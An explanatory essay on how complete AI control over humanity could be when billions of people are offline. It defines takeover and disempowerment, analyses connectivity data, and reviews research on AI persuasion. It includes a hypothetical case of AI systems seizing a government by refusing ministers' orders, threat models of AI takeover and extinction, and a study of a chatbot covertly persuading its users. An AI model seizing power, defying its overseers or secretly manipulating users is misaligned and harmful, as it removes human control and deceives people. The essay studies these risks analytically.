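# How complete could AI control over humanity be when billions of people are offline?

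## What would it mean for AI control over humanity to be complete?

Philosophers, AI researchers and governments have discussed the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take power away from humanity as a whole, or even cause its extinction. In many accounts, this would happen through computer networks, by means of hacked systems, automated factories, persuasive messages, or the software that runs banks and ministries. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76 per cent of people use the internet, which leaves about 2 billion who do not use it directly (ITU, 2026). A few small Indigenous groups, known as uncontacted peoples, avoid lasting contact with outsiders of any kind.

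How could AI take power from humanity if a quarter of people never go online? That depends on what taking power means and what being offline protects a person from. Writers on AI risk use the same few terms for quite different outcomes, so those terms need defining first.

### Three measures of completeness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a future in which AI systems end up "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". The phrase combines three claims, about how many people are affected ("~all", meaning nearly all), how much of the world's decisive power humans have lost ("disempowering"), and how long the loss lasts ("permanently"). Decisive power is the kind that settles a matter when others object, such as control of armies, money, energy supply and state institutions.

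AI systems could control people who are offline and unaware of it, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a country has its capital on the coast and a few hundred villages in the mountains. Its government has handed its treasury, police dispatch and army supply lines to AI systems, and one spring those systems stop following ministers' instructions. Officials who object find that their orders are not carried out and their salaries stop. Within a week, nobody in the capital can overrule the systems. The villages have no internet and the road to them is bad, so they don't hear of the change until a trader arrives in late summer. Yet from that first week, the systems decide whether anyone repairs the road, whether the clinic gets its vaccines, whose claim to the pasture stands and whether soldiers come.

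Measured by power, the takeover of this country was complete in a week. Its breadth depends on whether one counts the few thousand people who noticed or the whole population, which now lives under decisions it cannot contest. Its duration is still unknown. If a garrison cuts the electricity to the data centre in the autumn and the ministers return, the takeover will have lasted only a summer. By contrast, a faulty software update that darkened every screen on Earth for a day would affect billions of people without transferring power to anyone.

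Duration is the hardest of the three to establish because it can't be observed at a single moment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point with two quantities. The first, *H*, represents how much effective influence humans have at a given moment, on an uncalibrated scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (strong influence). The second, *Q*, is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. A society can have a very low *H* and still have a good chance of recovery if it retains people and institutions able to take decisions back. They also acknowledge that *H* doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. That is an important omission here, because the mountain villagers might run their own affairs entirely and have no voice in anything else.

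Arguments about AI can also overlook how much power is at issue. A common argument holds that AI systems with many different goals would pursue power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this does not establish how much power they would pursue. Most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world. Showing that AI systems would seek some power therefore falls well short of showing that they would permanently disempower humanity to get more of it, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this stronger claim.

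### What the main terms mean

*Influence* is the mildest outcome. AI influences people when it changes what they believe, want or do, either directly or through someone or something they depend on. People can be influenced a good deal and still govern themselves.

*Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to steer their collective future, whether or not they survive or live well. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes at least three conditions that the word covers. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, where power is roughly the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over a team but does not dominate it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their good. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement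 means that humans lose their say in the direction of civilisation, and this is the condition closest to disempowerment as defined here.

The new order has disenfranchised the mountain villagers, along with everyone else in the country, but it has not incapacitated them as long as the harvest is good. Whether it dominates them depends on whether power over people counts as domination when nobody uses it. On the view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, having the power is enough, and the villagers came under domination months before the trader arrived.

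Bales also describes a much larger version of the same situation. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and lives well on them, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. Bales leaves partly open whether this is disempowerment, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks the situation is. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the villages or the galaxy and still disagree about whether to call it disempowerment.

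An *AI takeover* is a more specific event in which AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. It excludes power that AI systems acquire by paying or trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. It also does not require any deaths, which Redwood Research treats as a separate question.

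*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. It distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy.

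*Lock-in* is an order so stable that nobody can change it for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the subject, defines that as centuries, millennia or longer. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which appears in *what is lock in*, calls lock-in global when the fixed values apply to all life that originated on Earth, which would include people who are offline. Lock-in does not require AI systems to be in charge. Human regimes have always struggled to keep their supporters loyal across generations, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could remove this difficulty by making it possible to store and copy an entire regime, much as people now copy a constitution or a scripture.

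*Extinction* means that no humans are left alive. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, and neither would the collapse of every state and industry. They treat irreversible collapse, in which survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, as a separate outcome. Redwood Research counts an extinction as a result of AI takeover if it happens because of the takeover and within 300 years of it.

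These outcomes can overlap, but none automatically leads to the next. Evidence that AI could disrupt the world economy does not show that it could end civilisation, let alone cause human extinction. Arguing that one outcome would lead to another requires a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. Sienicki and Sienicki outline the general form for catastrophes: a hazardous process begins, it has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and survival or recovery then fails. They insist that each transition needs its own argument. Where people live and what they depend on mainly affect how the damage spreads and whether recovery fails.

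Every threat model also has a *required reach*, the share of humanity that it must affect directly to succeed. In the invented country, the required reach was a few thousand people in one city, and perhaps fewer, given how much the ministries had already handed over. A plan to kill everyone by infection would have a required reach close to all of humanity. So would a process that made the planet uninhabitable, although nobody would have to find the victims. The size of the offline population is evidence against a threat model only if the model's required reach includes people it cannot affect.

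### Offline, self-sufficient and out of reach

Most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating three conditions as one.

Being offline means only that a person does not use the internet. ITU counts users separately from network coverage, so someone with a strong signal at home still counts as offline if they never go online. A widow in a city flat may never have owned a computer or a smartphone, but her pension, her tap water and the bread in the corner shop all reach her through systems that other people, or their software, run over networks. She is about as exposed to a failure of those systems as a neighbour who is online, and a police officer could reach her door in ten minutes.

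A community is self-sufficient to the degree that it can provide its members with food, water, heat and medical care without goods from outside. Being offline doesn't necessarily make it more self-sufficient. A farm with its own well, solar panels and a satellite dish may be more self-sufficient than an offline village that buys seed, fertiliser and medicine every year. A community can also meet some of its needs but not others. For example, a village can grow all its own grain and still lose children to an infection that a bought antibiotic would have cured.

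A place is out of physical reach if no person or machine can get there, or get there in time, or if the trip isn't worth making. This depends on who is trying to reach it. A valley too remote for a tax inspector on a mule may be an easy flight for a drone. A place can also be remote without meeting the other two conditions. The crew of a submarine under the polar ice, for example, is extremely hard to reach but would starve without its home port. Uncontacted peoples come closest to meeting all three conditions, but they remain isolated partly because outsiders who could enter their land choose not to.

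The conditions protect against different things. Staying offline keeps out messages that arrive over the internet, at least until a relative or a radio announcer repeats them. Stored grain helps when trade stops, but not against soldiers. Distance may slow soldiers or an epidemic, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what happens in the capital. Even if two billion people are offline, it doesn't follow that AI could never get to them, because the figure is about the first condition and the conclusion is about the third.

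### Two intuitions about dispersal

Many people's first reaction to the idea of AI ending or ruling humanity is that there are too many of us in too many places. Sienicki and Sienicki develop this intuition more carefully. Human populations are spread across the globe, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some ways of adapting could outlast present institutions. An AI-driven process that wrecked those institutions would therefore need some additional mechanism to kill all the survivors. People may also be protected by not relying on shared systems, since one fault can bring down all the institutions that use the same models and infrastructure. The intuition applies to disempowerment as well as extinction. Disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic way back remains, and communities outside the new order, with their own skills and habits of self-government, might provide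 one.

The opposite intuition is that dispersal doesn't matter once the centres of power are lost. Carlsmith compares humans to chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Carlsmith thinks the important question is whether humans have been left out of the competition for power, not which AI systems win it. One could add that chimpanzees are dispersed, offline and self-sufficient, yet have no say over whether their forest stays standing. Carlsmith does not consider the argument from chimpanzees conclusive, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate, and human control over other species also has limits. Kulveit and colleagues point to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for art and stronger ties between tribes, but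 remain marginal within modern states.

A more drastic version of this second intuition concerns survival. A Redwood Research essay argues that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of *industrial expansion*, the very fast growth of AI-run industry that uses up land, energy and materials. Living somewhere remote would not protect people from an industry large enough to boil the oceans. But the essay also argues that keeping people alive would take so few of the industry's resources that even a very slight motive could be enough.

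The two camps disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind. The survival of a few villages in the mountains can be good news to someone worried about extinction, but it doesn't help with disempowerment, where the concern is who would be making the decisions. The disagreement does not go away once the terms are fixed. Even if both camps accept that the capital in the invented country has fallen and will not be retaken, they could still disagree about whether the villages can feed themselves after the last fertiliser delivery, and about whether the new order would ever have a use for their valley.

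## Who is offline, and how cut off are they?

Most offline people have a mobile signal at home but don't use it to go online. Few live like the villagers in the invented country, at the end of a bad road and out of range of any network. Many own a phone that makes calls, and many are children whose parents may well be online. Some groups avoid the outside world altogether, but they probably have fewer than 100,000 members in total.

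### How ITU counts internet users

The estimate of 2 billion offline people dates from November 2026, when ITU put the number of internet users at 6.3 billion. 63 per cent of rural people use the internet, compared with 82 per cent of city dwellers, but four of ITU's measures show that living in a poor country makes a far bigger difference than living in the countryside.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
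|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Average monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

ITU's *Indicator* counts a person as an internet user if they have gone online at least once in the past three months, on any device and in any location. A farmer who watched one football clip on a nephew's phone ten weeks ago therefore counts the same as an office worker who is online all day. Indirect use doesn't count, so a woman who has her grandson look up the price of maize for her is still counted as offline.

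Much of the count comes from models. Household surveys are expensive, and ITU (2025) acknowledges that relatively few countries run them and that results can take two years or more to appear. ITU fills the gaps with estimates that draw on mobile subscriptions, prices and national income, then projects each country's figure to the current year using past growth there and in countries with similar levels of use. The surveys rarely include children under five, so ITU advises caution about the total number of users.

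The totals therefore change after publication. ITU first estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024 (IT-Online, 2024), then raised the figure to 5.8 billion. The revision was larger than that year's growth, which ITU had originally put at 227 million people. ITU has since lowered its estimate of the offline population in 2025 from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion.

The breakdowns by income and location change even more between releases. The figures ITU (2025) released a year earlier put internet use at 23 per cent in low-income countries, nine points below the latest estimate, and at 85 per cent in urban areas, three points above the latest. New survey data, or changes in how ITU groups countries and places, are more likely explanations than city dwellers giving up the internet while global use was growing. The 2 billion figure is rounded and could easily be off by a couple of hundred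 million.

### Most offline people have a signal

If the 6.3 billion people online are 76 per cent of humanity, about 2 billion people are offline. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, which is enough for basic mobile internet. The other 3 per cent are about 250 million people. Even if all of them are offline, the remaining 1.75 billion offline people, or seven in eight, live where a suitable phone could connect.

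The coverage figure would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that most offline people have a signal. ITU collects coverage data from operators, regulators and ministries, and where a country sends none, it uses published reports or extends the trend of the previous five years. Even if these sources were so optimistic that 500 million people really had no signal, three quarters of offline people would still have one. Some people without a signal at home go online by satellite dish or on trips to town, which makes the share of offline people with a signal slightly larger.

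GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade association, gives a much higher number of unconnected people, 3.4 billion, because it counts as connected only the 4.8 billion people who use mobile internet on their own device. It divides everyone else into two groups. The *coverage gap* is people with no mobile internet signal, who numbered about 270 million at the end of 2025 according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνολογία* (2026), a Greek news report on the GSMA study. The *usage gap* is the 3.1 billion people who have a signal but don't use it.

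The usage gap includes some people who go online. Skai.gr also reports that 650 million people use mobile internet only on shared or borrowed devices. Device owners, the usage gap and the coverage gap already add up to 100 per cent of humanity, so these borrowers must fall inside the usage gap. Excluding them lowers GSMA's total from 3.4 billion to about 2.75 billion, still well above ITU's revised figure of 2.1 billion for the same year. The remaining difference is probably due in part to people who connect only through a computer or home broadband, and in part to differences in how young children are counted.

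Children also make up much of the usage gap. In the GSMA study, 70 per cent of the people in the gap have no device of their own, but only about one in three adults who don't use mobile internet lacks one. To bring the average up to 70 per cent, children would have to be about 55 per cent of the group if none of them had a device, and more if some did. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* gives a separate count that supports this. The non-users it counts in low- and middle-income countries include 810 million women and 595 million men, about 1.4 billion people, which is well under half of the 3.4 billion. A six-year-old whose parents both carry smartphones is in the usage gap but is not cut off from the connected world.

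Many offline people can also take a phone call. Worldwide, 84 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, a larger share than use the internet. The difference is especially large in Africa, where 66 per cent own a phone and 36 per cent are online, according to the ITU data for 2025 in Odendaal's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (2026). The two percentages cover slightly different age groups, but they imply that at least roughly three in ten Africans have a phone and do not go online.

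### Why people with a signal stay offline

In GSMA's surveys in low- and middle-income countries, the cost of a handset was the biggest barrier to mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest kind of internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44 per cent of their average monthly income, and 76 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Data costs extra. By a widely used standard, a basic monthly data package is affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of average national income per person. ITU puts the median price at 1.2 per cent worldwide but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries.

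GSMA estimates that a 30-dollar smartphone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion people who live within coverage, and a 20-dollar one for about 2.2 billion. But phone prices are rising, partly because AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and their demand has driven up the price of the chips that also go into phones. Memory prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose by another 80 to 90 per cent in the spring. Vivek Badrinath, GSMA's director general, says in The Standard's *AI driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online* that many manufacturers have scaled back their work on cheap phones. GSMA has an interest in cheaper handsets because its members sell the connections, but the data on memory prices come partly from the market analysts Counterpoint Research.

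A cheap phone wouldn't bring everyone online. GSMA also lists low literacy, safety worries, and a shortage of relevant content as barriers. Someone who struggles to read, and whose language few websites use, may get little from a smartphone even if it were free.

Women face more of these obstacles than men. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* (2026) puts the number of women in low- and middle-income countries who own no mobile phone at 385 million, and notes that sharing a phone is common in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia. GSMA found that the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet tends to be two to three times wider in the countryside than in cities. Village averages can therefore hide differences within households. In a house with one smartphone, the husband may be online every day and the wife never, although he can tell her any news he reads.

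Some people could afford the internet but choose to do without it. They are hard to count, because people who tell a survey that the internet has nothing to offer them may also be short of money or unable to read. The best-known communities that restrict technology on principle are the Amish of North America, who number about 400,000. They live among and trade with connected neighbours, and their rules vary by congregation. Many congregations allow a shared telephone outside the home, and some allow more for business.

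### The most isolated people

*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) reports that people in the coverage gap live mainly in poor, rural and thinly populated places. A few scattered households with little to spend seldom bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of building and powering a mast. In the rural areas of low-income countries, nearly 30 per cent of people had no possibility of connecting, according to ITU's *Facts and Figures* (2024). People without a signal may still have roads, markets and radio.

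Distance alone is also a poor guide to who is offline. About 240 people live on Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic more than 2,400 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land. It has no airport, and the voyage from Cape Town usually takes about a week, yet the islanders have internet access. Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter at Antarctic research stations, when some stations can't count on a ship or plane for months. The crews keep in touch by satellite and live on food and fuel from other continents.

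Uncontacted peoples are a different case because they deliberately avoid outsiders. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by the Indigenous rights campaign organisation Survival International, counts at least 196 such groups in 10 countries. About 95 per cent of them live in the Amazon, and Brazil alone has 124. Others live in the Chaco dry forests of Paraguay and Bolivia, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands.

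The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Andamans, are an entire people without contact, while the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa of Halmahera, in Indonesia, belong to a larger tribe and have some relatives who deal with outsiders. Survival International stresses that all these groups know outsiders exist and have chosen to stay away, often after earlier encounters that brought violence and disease. Some groups mark their hunting paths with crossed spears as a warning.

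Researchers cannot survey uncontacted groups directly, so the count depends on indirect evidence. Survival's researchers spend long periods with neighbouring communities and recently contacted people, and they work with Indigenous organisations in all 10 countries. Brazil's government also monitors some groups from the air. Survival says uncontacted peoples have become better documented over the past 25 years because communications are easier, monitoring has improved, and pressure on their forests has forced some of them into view. A rising count of groups therefore does not show that more people are choosing isolation. The total is a minimum, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns on these groups' behalf, although its many local partners give it better evidence than most outsiders have.

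Survival estimates that there are about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa. If all 196 uncontacted groups were that large, they would total about 98,000 people, or one in every 85,000 people in the world. The real total is probably a good deal lower, since some groups may consist of only a few families.

Outsiders have already recorded where at least some of these isolated groups live, and loggers and miners often don't leave them alone. Brazilian officials photographed uncontacted groups during overflights in 2008 and 2010. On Halmahera, mining companies had known about the Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years before most people outside the island heard of them. In Grattan's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025), Survival's research director Fiona Watson recalls that Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro put an evangelical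 pastor in charge of the government unit for uncontacted peoples, which gave the pastor access to the groups' coordinates.

### How fast the gaps are closing

Mobile coverage has spread quickly. In Africa outside the Mediterranean region, about half the population had no mobile internet signal in 2014 and a quarter had none in 2019, according to News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage* (2026). The latest figure for Africa is 9 per cent. Worldwide, networks reached another 40 million people in 2025, and the share of people without coverage fell from 4 per cent to 3 per cent.

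Use has grown more slowly. TelecomTV's *Mobile usage gap remains stubbornly wide as 5G advances* (2025) reports that the usage gap fell from 40 per cent of the world's population in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2024. It was still 38 per cent at the end of 2025. About 160 million people began using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024. In Africa, networks cover 92 per cent of people, but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). A new mast moves the people around it from the coverage gap into the usage gap, where they stay until they buy phones and data.

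ITU's figures suggest that the offline population is shrinking by about 100 million people a year, from a revised 2.1 billion in 2025 to 2 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would reach zero in two decades. Progress will probably be slower, since the people who remain offline will tend to be the poorest and hardest to serve, and phone prices are rising. But ITU's revisions are so large that two years of data aren't enough to establish the pace.

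Satellites could close most of the coverage gap much sooner. Older satellite internet needs a dish, which a village can share, but newer services connect directly to ordinary phones. They use radio frequencies that phones already support, so a recent handset only needs a clear view of the sky. The American operator T-Mobile launched a commercial service of this kind with SpaceX's satellites in July 2025, starting with text messages. Elsewhere, such a service generally needs permission from the national regulator and a partner with the right frequencies, so a satellite that passes over a country won't necessarily serve it.

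Even perfect satellite coverage would bring few people online by itself, because most offline people already live within range of a signal. If every inhabited place on Earth had a signal tomorrow, GSMA's 270 million people without coverage would move into the usage gap, which counts people who have coverage but don't use it. The offline total would stay at 3.4 billion until some of those people got a suitable phone and paid for a connection.

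## Can AI influence people who never use the internet?

AI can influence people who are offline, but usually only through other people. If a grandmother plants her maize a week early because her grandson told her a chatbot's answer about the rains, AI has influenced her, even though she has never used a smartphone. How much AI influences her depends on how many people around her use it, how much it sways them and how much they repeat to her.

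### Routes to an offline person

Relatives are the most obvious people to pass on AI's influence, since they can repeat at home what they read online. A village head or the owner of the busiest shop can reach more people. Some projects rely on such go-betweens by design. In Malawi, advisers with smartphones put farmers' questions to Ulangizi, a farming chatbot run by the charity Opportunity International, and tell them the answers. A farmer can therefore follow its advice on a sick crop without owning any phone.

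Radio and television can reach many offline people at once. AI can write a script, translate it into a local language and read it aloud in a convincing voice, so stations with few staff can make programmes cheaply. In October 2024, the Polish station Off Radio Kraków went on air with AI-generated presenters, then dropped them after about a week of public criticism. A broadcast can't answer each listener's doubts the way a chatbot can, and someone at the station normally decides what to air.

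People who are offline can talk to AI directly through a telephone voice service. In December 2024, OpenAI opened a number that let people in the United States speak to ChatGPT from any phone, even a landline. A similar service elsewhere could reach many people who own a phone but don't go online, if it handled their languages well and the calls were cheap. It could also call people who hadn't asked to be contacted.

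AI can influence people who are offline through teachers, clergy and officials, who have authority over them. A teacher who asks a chatbot to draft a history lesson may give forty children its version of events, and a preacher can do the same with a sermon. Officials can have more influence because their decisions bind even people who disagree with them. In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, included ChatGPT's answers in a ruling that an insurer must pay for an autistic child's treatment. The answers agreed with the ruling and may not have changed it, but they could have affected the family even if they had never heard of ChatGPT.

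Researchers know much more about how chatbots affect their users than about what those users pass on to others. Any estimate of AI's indirect effect on people who are offline therefore has to draw on separate evidence about AI use, persuasion and word of mouth.

### How many people in poor countries use AI

Most of these routes need a carrier who uses AI, and in the poorest countries few people do. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or speech, in the first quarter of 2026. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) puts the company's figures at 27.5 per cent in developed countries and 15.4 per cent in the developing world, a gap 1.5 percentage points wider than in the second half of 2025.

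AI use in much of Africa is well below the average for the developing world. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts it at under 10 per cent of working-age people in most sub-Saharan countries. It also reports that in May 2025, ChatGPT received 50 times as many visits per internet user from high-income countries as from low-income ones. That comparison covers only internet users, so a lack of internet access can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap exists because people in some countries prefer other chatbots.

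The estimates for individual countries are uncertain. Microsoft bases its figures on anonymous usage data from its own platforms, adjusted for the devices people use and for internet access. When it has too little data for a country, it uses the regional average, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that this affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Microsoft's figure for Kenya in late 2025 was 8.1 per cent, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*. Yet a survey-based report covered in ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* places Kenya first in the world. That report puts the number of generative AI users worldwide at 2.42 billion, about two and a half times as many as Microsoft's percentage implies. Such surveys often draw on people already online, which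 probably explains much of the difference in Kenya.

Even at the low figure of 8.1 per cent, a settlement with 500 working-age adults would have about 40 people who use AI and could pass on its answers to others. AI users are more likely to live in towns, so a remote village of that size might have only two or three. But if one of them is the schoolteacher, most families in the village have an indirect link to a chatbot.

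### What AI persuasion does to the people it talks to

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from conversations that people agreed to have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

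The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI, 43 of them returned and still lost to it by 4.1 points.

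AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, though it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Normally it sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

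That finding matters for people who are offline, because retelling removes most of the claims that gave AI its edge. A nephew who reports a long exchange with a chatbot will remember two or three of its dozens of claims. A voice service on a basic phone would also lose some of that edge, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. However, the nephew has the advantage that his listeners already know and trust him. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they caution that AI may not outdo persuaders with that advantage.

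AI also affected what people did with their money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these gains faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among people who answered a follow-up survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

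In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot pushes an opinion without telling users. They recruited American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

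The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, showed a small effect. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about the economy, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never encountered an argument about basic income. Those who did usually got a sentence or two in a conversation about something else, and seeing more of these arguments didn't make people noticeably easier to persuade. Users in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The researchers had told the chatbot to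 be restrained, so a company that worried less about getting caught might have more success.

The 21-point result is high partly because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately after the conversation and chose a subject on which few Americans hold firm views. In an experiment on the US presidential race described by the psychology news site PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Velez and colleagues didn't check whether the 21-point shift lasted. In a smaller test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained after three weeks.

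### How far messages travel beyond their first audience

Radio offers better evidence on second-hand influence than chatbots do, because economists have studied places where only some people could receive a broadcast. The best-known case is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when Hutu extremists led the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which had close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

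Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill could block the radio signal to one village while another nearby received it clearly. Villages in the same district that differed only in reception should have been about equally prone to violence without the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within districts, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people took part in the violence.

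By this estimate, the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total. Some lived in villages that could not receive it. The broadcasts added about 6,000 participants to the violence by organised militias where there was a signal, and another 16,000 through their effect on neighbouring villages. Violence by people outside the militias did not appear to spread this way. The message seems to have spread furthest where an organisation was ready to act on it and recruit others.

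The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he argues that the station RTLM probably did not cover the whole country and that most of the killing took place before its most inflammatory broadcasts. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, about 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, often a local official or a group of violent men going from house to house. Straus concludes that radio had a real but marginal effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and showing everyone else who was in charge.

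The two accounts differ on the station's range. Straus cites court testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, while Yanagizawa-Drott uses government records that put it at 1,000 watts. Both kinds of evidence also have weaknesses, since a signal in a village doesn't prove that anyone listened, and prisoners may misremember or hide their motives. But the conclusions are closer than they first appear. If the station accounted for 10 per cent of perpetrators, then 90 per cent would have taken part without it, and both accounts give personal recruitment a large role.

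Radio has also persuaded people to stop fighting. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducted children to use as soldiers, scattered across remote parts of central Africa after 2008. Local stations broadcast appeals from fighters' families and former rebels, and explained how to surrender safely. In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) also used terrain to separate places with a good signal from those without. Their published estimates, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), are that the messages prevented about 1,151 deaths between 2008 and 2015 and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who left the group.

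Many people heard these messages without owning a radio. Armand and colleagues cite a survey of two affected counties in South Sudan, in which 33 per cent of households owned a radio and 27 per cent could receive the signal, yet 65 per cent had heard the messages, largely because people listened in shared places. In the researchers' own survey of former fighters, 94 per cent had heard other members of the group discuss the broadcasts. That survey could include only people who had left the group, so it may overstate how much the messages mattered to those who stayed.

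### An illustration with made-up numbers

A calculation shows how AI's influence might shrink when it reaches offline people through someone online. Suppose that 60 per cent of offline people have an online confidant, someone they trust and talk to regularly. Suppose also that every confidant has an openly persuasive conversation with AI that raises their support for a policy by 21 points, and that a fifth of that shift passes to the offline person. The average shift among all offline people is then 0.60 × 0.20 × 21, or about 2.5 points, so about 25 more people in every 1,000 would support the policy.

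Only the 21 points come from an experiment. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Average shift among offline people |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 points |
| Only 15.4% of confidants have the conversation | 0.4 points |
| The shift fades as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up | 0.4 points |
| Confidants get eight weeks of covert persuasion instead | 0.1 points |
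| Confidants pass on the whole shift | 12.6 points |

The second row uses the share of working-age people in developing countries who use AI at all. Even that overstates AI's reach, since few of them will discuss the policy in question with it. If the effect also fades with time, the average falls below a tenth of a point.

The share that confidants pass on is the hardest number to defend. The Rwandan estimates imply no spread among ordinary civilians, but among militia members the indirect effect was more than two and a half times the direct one. Taking part in violence is very different from supporting a policy, so neither result can replace the figure of one fifth. They do suggest that no single fraction will fit every community. A respected elder, for example, might persuade far more people than a teenager would.

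People may also change their minds without becoming advocates. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made participants less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. Someone who has only become less sure may have little to tell the family. However, the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that, in an experiment, people were more willing to share opposing arguments when they believed AI had written them.

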